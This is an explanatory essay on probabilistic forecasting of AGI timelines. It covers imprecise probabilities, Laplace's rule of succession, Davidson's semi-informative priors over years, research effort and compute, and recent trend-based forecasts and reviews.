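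The philosopher Roger White raised a different problem in 2010. In his example, you know nothing about a claim, so your interval for it is 0 to 1. Someone who knows whether the claim is true writes it on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. The coin is tossed, and you see it land with the claim facing up. You now know that the claim is true exactly if the coin landed heads, so the two must have the same probability.

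Heads had a probability of 1/2 before the toss. Now any distribution that gave the claim probability x also gives heads probability x, so your interval for heads widens to 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the negation had landed face up. White argued that seeing one side of a fair coin is irrelevant to whether it landed heads, so heads should stay at 1/2, and the claim should then get 1/2 too.

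James Joyce, a philosopher who defends imprecise probabilities, replied that what you see is relevant. Suppose the claim is that AGI will arrive in the first decade, and you had given it a probability of 1/10. Seeing it face up should lower your probability for heads to 1/10, because the statement on top is probably false. The observation leaves your probability for heads unchanged only if you had given the claim exactly 1/2, and a person with no definite probability for the claim cannot assume that.

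This answers the charge of irrelevance, but the result is still awkward. You know before looking that whichever side you see, you will be left with no definite probability for heads, so if you had to bet on the coin, you might prefer not to look.

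## What does Laplace's rule say about AI timelines, and what did Davidson change?

Forecasters can use Laplace's rule of succession to get a single probability for AGI instead of an interval from 0 to 1. The rule assumes that every trial, such as a year of research, has the same unknown chance of success, and it spreads probability evenly over the possible values of that chance rather than over dates.

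### The sunrise problem

Laplace's own example was the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, if all we know is that it has risen on each of the N days so far. Three sunrises hardly justify certainty about a fourth, even though the observed frequency is 100%. Laplace assumed that the sun has a constant chance p of rising each day and treated every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

For a given p, the probability of N sunrises in a row is p^N. Averaging this over all values of p gives ∫₀¹ p^N dp = 1/(N + 1). The same calculation gives 1/(N + 2) for N + 1 sunrises in a row. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability of another sunrise after N of them, (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is 4/5 after three sunrises. When some trials fail, the same method gives the next trial a (s + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success after s successes in n trials, as if we had seen one success and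 one failure before we started.

Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), applied the rule to AGI. It counted each year since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the usual starting point of AI research, as one trial. By the end of 2020, 64 trials had failed. The rule then gives a probability of 65/66 that the next year fails too, 66/67 for the year after, and so on up to 80/81 for 2036. Multiplying these sixteen fractions cancels everything except 65/81, so the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is 1 − 65/81, or about 20%.

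Davidson thought this too high because the rule starts with an absurdly high probability of success, 1/2 on the first trial. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to his report, points out that the people at Dartmouth should then have given AGI a 50% chance within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Even someone who knew nothing else about AI could know that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. If we start out too optimistic, our estimate is still too high after we account for the failures.

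His other objection is a form of partition dependence. Ten years contain ten yearly trials, but also five two-year trials or 120 monthly ones, and the rule gives a different probability of AGI in the first ten years for each. But the forecast that Davidson wanted, for 2036 after 64 years of failure, hardly changes:

| Length of a trial | AGI within the first ten years | AGI by 2036, after 64 years without it |
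|---|---|---|
| Two years | 83% | 19.5% |
| One year | 91% | 19.8% |
| One month | 99% | 20.0% |

With k trials a year, the forecast is 16k/(80k + 1), which approaches 20% as k grows. Trial length strongly affects what we should have believed in 1956, but by 2020 it made almost no difference because the long run of failures had outweighed the prior. The starting date matters far more. In Davidson's calculations with Laplace's rule, starting the count in 1800 lowers the forecast to 7%, and starting it in 2000 raises it to 43%.

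### A rule without trials

Trial length still matters when the record is short. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of estimating the chance of an earthquake in the next ten years in a region that has had none for the past ten. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/3 if a trial is a decade and 10/21, or about 48%, if a trial is a year. As trials get shorter, the probability approaches 1/2.

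Sevilla and Erdil recommend using this limit. After n years without a success, the probability of at least one success in the next m years is m/(n + m), whatever unit we use for time. For AGI, with n = 64 and m = 16, this gives 16/80, or 20%. The formula also implies that our median estimate of the remaining wait always equals the wait so far, so at the end of 2020 it gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2084.

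The rule for events that have already happened comes from invariance. If successes arrive at a constant unknown rate λ, Jaynes's argument about changing the unit of time makes the prior over λ proportional to 1/λ. After S successes in n years, the probability of no success in the next m years is then (1 + m/n)^−S.

With no successes, this formula gives 1, so AGI would have no chance of ever arriving. The prior puts infinite weight on rates close to zero, and no run of failures can remove that weight. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one imaginary success, which brings back m/(n + m). So the 20% doesn't follow from invariance alone. They also warn that the rule is a poor guide when we have good reason to expect a long wait.

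Walley's model, with its caution parameter c set to 1, puts the probability of AGI by 2036 between 0 and the same 20%. Its most optimistic prior gives the next trial a 1/(n + 1) probability of success after n failures, so the probability of no AGI by 2036 is 64/65 × 65/66 × … × 79/80, or 64/80. Someone who accepts this model with c = 1 should treat the time-invariant rule's answer as an upper bound. Setting c to 2 raises the bound to 36%.

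### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept the repeated trials but replaced Laplace's prior with one that has four adjustable inputs:

- The start date is the point from which we count failures. He mostly used 1956.
- The trial definition is a calendar year in the results below, though he also tried research effort and computing power.
- The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the probability that the first trial produces AGI. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
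- The number of virtual successes, v, determines how strongly we hold to the first-trial probability as failures accumulate. Laplace's rule sets it at 1.

Davidson called the result a semi-informative prior when the inputs come from common sense and comparable past cases. It works as if we had observed vN trials before the start date, v of them successes. The fraction of successes is then 1/N, which is the probability that the first real trial succeeds. After n real failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is v/(vN + n), which equals 1/(N + n/v).

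Suppose N is 100 and 50 years of research fail. The probability for the next year then falls from 1/100 to 1/150 with one virtual success, to 1/600 with 0.1, and to 1/105 with ten. Davidson found the drop to 1/600 far too large, since 50 failures are not very surprising if the annual chance is 1/100. He preferred between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes, and generally used 1.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there is one virtual success, the probability of AGI in the next m years after n years of failure is m/(N − 1 + n + m). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2, and dropping the term N − 1 gives the time-invariant rule. Setting the first-trial probability at 1/300 therefore has the same effect on the forecast as adding 299 years of failure to the record in the time-invariant rule. The actual record in 2020 was only 64 years long, so the forecast depends mostly on the chosen first-trial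 probability.

The new prior also makes forecasts independent of trial length, provided that we choose the first-trial probability by considering a fixed period. Suppose we think that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years. This requires a first-trial probability of 1/181 with yearly trials, or 1/2161 with monthly trials. Both give the same forecasts, but we need to justify the 10%.

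### Where 1/300 comes from

Davidson looked for that justification in four groups of comparable cases, or reference classes. They suggest quite different first-trial probabilities:

| Comparison | Suggested first-trial probability | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that an established scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; about 1/300 on a conservative estimate and 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
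| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the first group he listed 11 achievements, which took a median of 75 years. Successful fields are easier to remember than failed ones, so to allow for this bias, his conservative estimate gives AGI only a 25% chance in its first 100 years. He used the second group as a check on the method, because if every ambitious technology had a high first-trial probability, we would expect an implausible number to arrive each decade.

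The third assumes that history contains two transformations comparable to AGI, and that the chance of one occurring in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This gives an upper limit for AGI, which is only one of the transformations that could occur. The figure for mathematical conjectures uses the best data, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

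Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak. He used his judgement to combine them into a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, "perhaps higher". He thought others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction.

The table shows the resulting forecasts, using one virtual success and a 1956 start. The last column shows the forecast updated to the end of 2026, assuming AGI has not arrived by then.

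| First-trial probability | AGI within the first 100 years | AGI by 2036, forecast at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, forecast at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 9.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The 2020 forecast varies by a factor of six across Davidson's preferred range for the first-trial probability. The other inputs matter less once that probability is low. If it is 1/300, using half a virtual success lowers the forecast from 4.2% to 3.6%. Moving the start date to 2000, roughly when a very large project could first afford a computer with the brain's processing power, raises it to 4.8%.

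If the count starts in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, the forecast falls to 0.22%. But that gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the forecast was about 3%. Assuming a 20% chance, as judged in 1956, that AGI is impossible also lowers the forecast to about 3%.

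Davidson concluded from this that researchers' long failure to build AGI is only weak evidence that it is far off, contrary to a common sceptical argument. In his framework, 64 years of failure reduce the annual probability only from 1/300 to 1/364. By his reasoning, anyone who put the probability of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must have expected, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

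### Why the forecast falls every year

At the end of 2026, after 70 failures and with ten years left until the end of 2036, the central forecast is 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6%. It is lower than the earlier 4.2% almost entirely because the period is shorter. A forecast for the next sixteen years would still be about 4.2%, because six more failures only lower the annual probability from 1/364 to 1/370.

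The forecast would have fallen by the same amount whatever AI systems had learned to do between 2020 and 2026, as long as they fell short of AGI. Davidson asked what forecast would be reasonable for someone who had been isolated since 1956 and received only annual reports on the resources going into AI and on whether AGI existed yet. When each calendar year is a trial, the forecast doesn't depend even on the resources. A year in which AI systems go from failing at a task to outperforming every human at it counts as one failure, the same as a year with no progress.

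Davidson deliberately left this evidence out because he wanted a starting point that other evidence could revise. He listed the omission among the framework's weaknesses and said it made his near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems of the time were far less capable than AGI. If systems come close to AGI, the omission makes those probabilities too low. A forecaster can correct for this only with evidence from outside the framework, and with a starting point of 2.6%, the correction may well matter more than the prior.

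### Are there really any trials?

Before publication, Davidson sought reviews from the economist Robin Hanson, the computer scientist Joe Halpern, and the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) begins with a complaint about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions, so readers can't rely on the introduction. The published report sets out its four inputs at the start, but readers learn only much later, for example, that the framework doesn't suit anyone confident that AGI will arrive by a particular date.

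Halpern objected to using a single probability. A coin we know to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a 1/2 probability of heads, although we know much more about the first. He preferred a set of probability distributions, each with a weight, and a decision rule that accounts for the lack of confidence.

Davidson's reply included an example of how this could matter. Suppose that investing in AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Suppose also that we have five equally weighted distributions, and AGI is far away on four of them and near on one. Averaging them makes investing worth 3/5, so someone who maximises expected value would not invest. But the most we could regret investing is 1, and the most we could regret not investing is 2, so someone who wants to minimise the worst regret would invest. Davidson accepted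 that merging the distributions suits only someone who maximises expected value. He had wanted to begin with the simplest analysis.

Other criticisms concern the trials. AI research builds on earlier work, so its chance of success is unlikely to be the same every year. Halpern pointed out that if AGI needs three breakthroughs, we would have to reset the inputs after each one, and that a hostile government or a war could also change the chance. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the framework useless, arguing that nothing in AI research is clearly a "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability that tells us about all later trials.

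Davidson's main reply, which he also discusses in his response to Hájek and Strasser, is that we can treat the framework as a family of distributions over the total input, such as years of research, that AGI will require, without believing in the trials. With one virtual success, the probability that AGI arrives in year n is (N − 1)/((N + n − 2)(N + n − 1)). If N is 300, a quarter of the probability falls in the first 100 years, half in the first 299, and a third after year 600. The "first trial" is then the first slice of the distribution, and we can judge the whole distribution by whether these proportions seem reasonable.

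He also argued that other distributions would change the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two if they reflected similar ignorance and agreed about the first 100 years. In one test, he assumed AGI required several independent achievements, each with its own prior. This moved probability from the early decades to later ones, raising the forecast from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred.

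That test assumes we don't know how many achievements are still missing. If we learn that three independent achievements remain, and Laplace's rule gives each about a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, the probability that all three arrive by then is about 0.2³, or 0.8%. So Halpern's point about breakthroughs holds for anyone who can tell which ones have already happened.

The reply answers the complaint about the first trial, but it gives up the repeated trials, which were the reason for using this family of distributions. Davidson conceded that without them the choice has no independent motivation. He defended the family as flexible enough for someone deeply uncertain about AGI, while admitting that his argument was not watertight. The family also can't represent a belief that AGI will probably arrive within a particular window, such as 2050 to 2070, though evidence about actual progress might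 support such a belief.

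## What changes if progress is counted in research effort or computing power instead of years?

The time-invariant rule gave a 20% probability of AGI by 2036 because, at the end of 2020, 16 of the 80 years from 1956 to 2036 were still to come. If progress is counted in research effort instead, and the total effort since 1956 quadruples between 2020 and 2036, then three quarters of all the effort up to 2036 comes after 2020, so the same formula, m/(n + m), gives 75%.

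Switching from years to months hardly changed the forecast, because it multiplied past and future trials by the same number. Switching to research effort changes the ratio of past to future trials, because a recent year contains more research than an early one. In the cube factory example, the first switch is like measuring sides in inches instead of feet, and the second is like measuring volume instead of length.

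Davidson tested several definitions of a trial while keeping Laplace's other inputs, and the probability of AGI by 2036 ranged from 14% to 71%. The 71% came from treating each researcher-year (one person's work for one year) as a trial, and it corresponds to total effort growing about 3.5-fold by 2036.

### Why count percentage increases?

Davidson called the researcher-year problem diminishing returns. He rejected the single researcher-year as a trial partly because it gives implausible forecasts when the number of researchers grows exponentially. The forecasts concentrate the probability of AGI around one period, such as 50 years into the research instead of 30 or 70, which is odd for someone deeply uncertain about the date. Even 1,000 years of failure would not lower the probability of AGI in the next year, because each new year adds the same share of the total effort so far.

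 By diminishing returns he meant that an extra researcher-year adds less when many have gone before it, which this way of counting ignores.

He prefers to define a trial as a 1% increase in the total research effort so far. Going from 100 to 101 researcher-years then counts the same as going from 10,000 to 10,100. If total effort grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of trials, about ten at 11% growth. A faster-growing field has more trials per year than a slower-growing one.

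To justify this, Davidson used a 1995 model of technological progress by the economist Charles Jones. If A is the level of AI technology and L is the number of researchers, the model is dA/dt = δLA^φ, where δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if earlier progress makes later research easier and negative if earlier progress makes it harder. As long as φ is below 1, A is proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is total research effort. A 1% rise in R therefore always raises A by the same percentage, which is 2.01% if φ is 1/2.

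He then assumed that every 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Some evidence supports the condition on φ, since research workforces grew exponentially in the twentieth century while technology improved at a roughly constant rate. The assumption about A is a judgement, and he acknowledged the simple alternative of giving every equal absolute rise in A the same chance. He chose the percentage scale, reasonably, because we don't know even the order of magnitude of the effort that AGI will take.

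He also needed a new first-trial probability for the new trials, which he derived from the one for calendar years. He took a typical field's growth rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. He then set the new probability so that both ways of counting would give the same forecast if AI research had grown at that rate. Judging by peer-reviewed papers, AI research was growing at about 11% a year.

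Each year of AI research therefore counts as about 2.5 years of typical research. The 64 years of failure become 160, and the 16 years to 2036 become 40. With a calendar first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast is 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or about 8%, up from 4% when counting years. The growth rates of AI research and of a typical field are both uncertain. The forecast would be 3.2% if AI research grew at 3% and 11% if it grew at 21%. If a typical field grows at 8.6% instead of 4.3%, the central forecast falls to 5.1%.

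### Counting computing power

For compute, a trial is a 1% increase in the amount used in the largest training run so far, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations). In 2020 the largest run trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3, using about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and costing around $4.6 million. Davidson assumed that compute would become a hundred times cheaper by 2036, and that the largest run would by then cost either $100 million or $100 billion.

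He also needed a way to convert research effort into compute. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. Total research effort roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute.

At this rate, the growth from one dollar's worth of compute in 1956 to GPT-3 counts as about 190 years of typical research. The growth expected by 2036 counts as another 37 years with the lower spending or 69 with the higher, which gives forecasts of about 7% and 12%. If a doubling of compute is worth as much as a doubling of research, the forecasts rise to 13% and 22%.

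His central estimate for compute is 15%, because he averaged this method with three others based on biology. One gives AGI a 50% chance by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does by the age of 30, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Another gives it no chance below 10²¹ FLOP, roughly what it would take to run a brain-sized program for two weeks while debugging it, and a 50% chance by the time a run matches all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The last is a log-uniform prior between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP.

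The evolution method gives a higher forecast than the lifetime method, 17% against 12%, even though its estimate of the compute needed for AGI is far higher. This is because it counts failures only from 10²¹ FLOP, a level AI had passed not long before 2020. So some of the increase from 4% to 15% comes from starting the count later, not from counting compute itself.

### The combined estimate

The table gives the forecasts for AGI by 2036, made at the end of 2020. The low and high columns change several inputs at once.

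| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Weighted combination | 1% | 8% | 18% |

In his central estimate, Davidson gave 30% of the weight to each way of counting progress (years, research effort and computing power) and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He gave computing power no weight in his low estimate, and gave computing power and research effort 40% each in his high one. He set these weights by intuition.

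He then used Bayes's theorem to update these starting weights on the failure to build AGI by 2020. That failure had a probability of 299/363, or 82%, under the calendar version and 299/459, or 65%, under the research-effort version. Equal starting weights on these two would become 56% for the calendar version and 44% for the research-effort version.

Leaving the weights alone would produce contradictions, and he used a button to illustrate this. Suppose we give equal weight to two hypotheses, that the button never makes a sound and that each press has a 50% chance of making one. The first press then has a 25% chance of making a sound. If we keep the weights equal after every silent press, the probability of three silent presses is 0.75³, or 42%. But it must be at least 50%, because we gave a 50% probability to the button never making a sound.

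Updating lowers the weight of an optimistic model only if the model includes enough failed trials. One compute model in Davidson's tests began in 1956 and treated a doubling of compute as equal to a doubling of research. Its weight fell from 50% to 23%, while the evolution model's weight rose from 50% to 55% because that model included so few failed trials. A forecaster can therefore keep a high forecast by starting the count late. Davidson also calculated that ruling out AGI by 2025 lowers the central forecast for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

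### Even spreads over computing power

Suppose we are sure only that training AGI will take between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP. If we spread probability evenly over the number of operations, 90% of it falls above 10⁴⁰ and only about 10⁻¹⁴ of it below 10²⁷. If we instead spread it evenly over the reciprocal, which is proportional to how many such systems a fixed amount of compute could train, all but a millionth of it falls below 10²⁷.

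A log-uniform prior gives each of the 20 orders of magnitude a 5% probability, so it puts 30% below 10²⁷ operations, whether we start from the number of operations or from its reciprocal.

Davidson kept 20% of the probability for amounts of computing power above 10⁴¹, which leaves 4% for each of the 20 orders of magnitude below it. A footnote in the copy on Open Philanthropy's website gives the remaining steps. AI had passed 2.7 of those orders by 2020 without reaching AGI, and redistributing their probability over the remaining orders raises each to about 4.5%. The lower spending would cover another 3.3 orders by 2036, which gives a 15% chance of AGI by then. The higher spending would cover 6.3, which gives 28% (29% in the main text).

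Here, each order of magnitude that passes without AGI makes AGI more likely in the next one, because the remaining probability is spread over fewer orders of magnitude. The rule of succession has the opposite effect. If AGI had not arrived by 10⁴⁰ FLOP, the probability of it arriving in the next order of magnitude would be 4/24, or 17%.

The rule-of-succession framework works poorly with an upper limit because its distributions have long tails. Davidson gave the example of someone who rules out AGI below 10²⁰ FLOP and is 90% sure that 10⁴⁰ will be enough. If each order of magnitude counts as a trial and the prior includes one virtual success, this person must put more than half the probability below 10²³. Raising the 90% to 95% puts about half of it below 10²¹. Slightly more confidence about a distant limit should not make AGI so much more likely within the next order of magnitude.

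A log-uniform prior avoids that problem, but he warned that an arbitrary end-point makes the probabilities arbitrary. The figure of 10⁴¹ covers only computation in nervous systems, and simulating the environments in which animals evolved would take more, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. If we raise the upper end by 20 orders of magnitude to 10⁶¹, the probability assigned to each order of magnitude falls from 4% to 2%, even though we have learned nothing new about current AI.

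The next table updates the calculation for larger training runs. It shows the probability of AGI by the time the largest run reaches 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly where the higher-spending scenario ends in 2036. Leading AI companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train their newest models, so the table includes three possible sizes for the largest run in 2026.

| Largest run so far without AGI | Upper end 10⁴¹ | Upper end 10⁶¹ |
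|---|---|---|
| About 10²³·⁷ FLOP (2020) | 28% | 13% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 20% | 8.9% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 16% | 6.8% |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 11% | 4.7% |

In the lower-spending scenario, the largest training run reaches only about 10²⁷ FLOP in 2036. If a run has already reached that size, the scenario's 15% estimate no longer applies, and the forecast for 2036 depends on how much further training runs grow.

### Does evolution tell us anything about neural networks?

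The evolution estimate comes from a report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which used several such "biological anchors" to forecast transformative AI. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, her colleague Holden Karnofsky defended the report against criticism from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Readers argued in the comments about whether the upper limit should affect the forecast at all.

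Someone asked a defender of the log-uniform prior what would change if brute-force evolution took 10⁶⁰ operations instead of 10⁴³. The defender answered that doubling the range from 20 to 40 orders of magnitude would cut the probability for a typical order of magnitude from about 5% to 2.5%, which is a large change. In the defender's view, if we know that 10⁴³ FLOP is enough for some task and 10²³ is not, a reasonable first guess is a 50% chance that 10³³ is enough. Computer scientists who know a slow algorithm for a problem often find a much faster one, and the running time of one method is often a useful guide to that of another.

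The critic replied that the upper limit based on evolution doesn't apply to neural networks, which might stop improving as they grow and never reach AGI, however much compute we use. The critic also thought that going from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁶ parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) was much more likely to produce AGI than going from 10²⁶ to 10³¹, though both are increases of five orders of magnitude.

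A log-uniform prior gives the two ranges equal probability, but the defender agreed that an unknown number is more likely to fall in the lower one, just as it is more likely to be between 11 and 16 than between 26 and 31. The defender had already made an exception for vast ranges. If a task is possible with 2^(2¹⁰⁰) FLOP but not with 2^(2¹⁰), a log-uniform prior has a median of about 2^(2⁹⁹). The defender would guess closer to 2^(2⁵⁰), which amounts to spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of the logarithm.

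For the range from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, this doubly logarithmic scale puts 38% of the probability below 10²⁷, compared with 30% on the ordinary logarithmic scale. But the 38% figure depends on the unit. If we count compute in units of 10²⁰ FLOP, the exponents run from 1 to 21 instead of 21 to 41, and the 38% becomes 64%. The ordinary logarithmic scale gives 30% in either unit.

I think the critic is right about neural networks. Evolution gives an upper limit on the compute needed by the most efficient possible method, because evolution is one of the methods available. But we can't infer from it how to spread the probability below that limit, or whether the methods companies are using will produce transformative AI within it. The defender accepted that nobody would rely on this consideration alone, and offered the 20% for the next four orders of magnitude only as a first guess.

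### Forecasts from measured trends

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead uses what AI systems can already do to estimate the compute required. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, which is a narrower target than AGI. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. They estimate how much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) it will take from the trend in either the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up engineers, or revenue.

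Their simplest model assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled engineers' speed, that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The speed-up minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

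The starting value is hard to measure. A study by the AI evaluator METR found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered too low, while Anthropic employees reported a speed-up of about 4 times in a survey. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, a starting value of 1.2 gives a date around May 2029, and 4 gives one around September 2027. That range is wide for a near-term forecast. New measurements can narrow it, but we can't say the same of the end-points of a log-uniform prior.

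After weighing all the evidence, the three forecasters gave median dates of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland), assuming that companies go as fast as technically feasible. Lifland gave a 10% chance to a date after October 2070.

In November 2026, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* moved the dates much closer. It unanimously predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of AI replacing the best researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought that many people were reacting to evidence they should have taken into account months earlier.

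*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), groups current methods under headings such as expert surveys, prediction markets, compute-based models and trend extrapolation. It has no separate heading for priors based on comparable past cases, like Davidson's. The review finds that forecasts from several methods have moved earlier, but that too few have come due for anyone to check how well calibrated they are.

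Forecasts still depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues report that changes in framing can move the estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.
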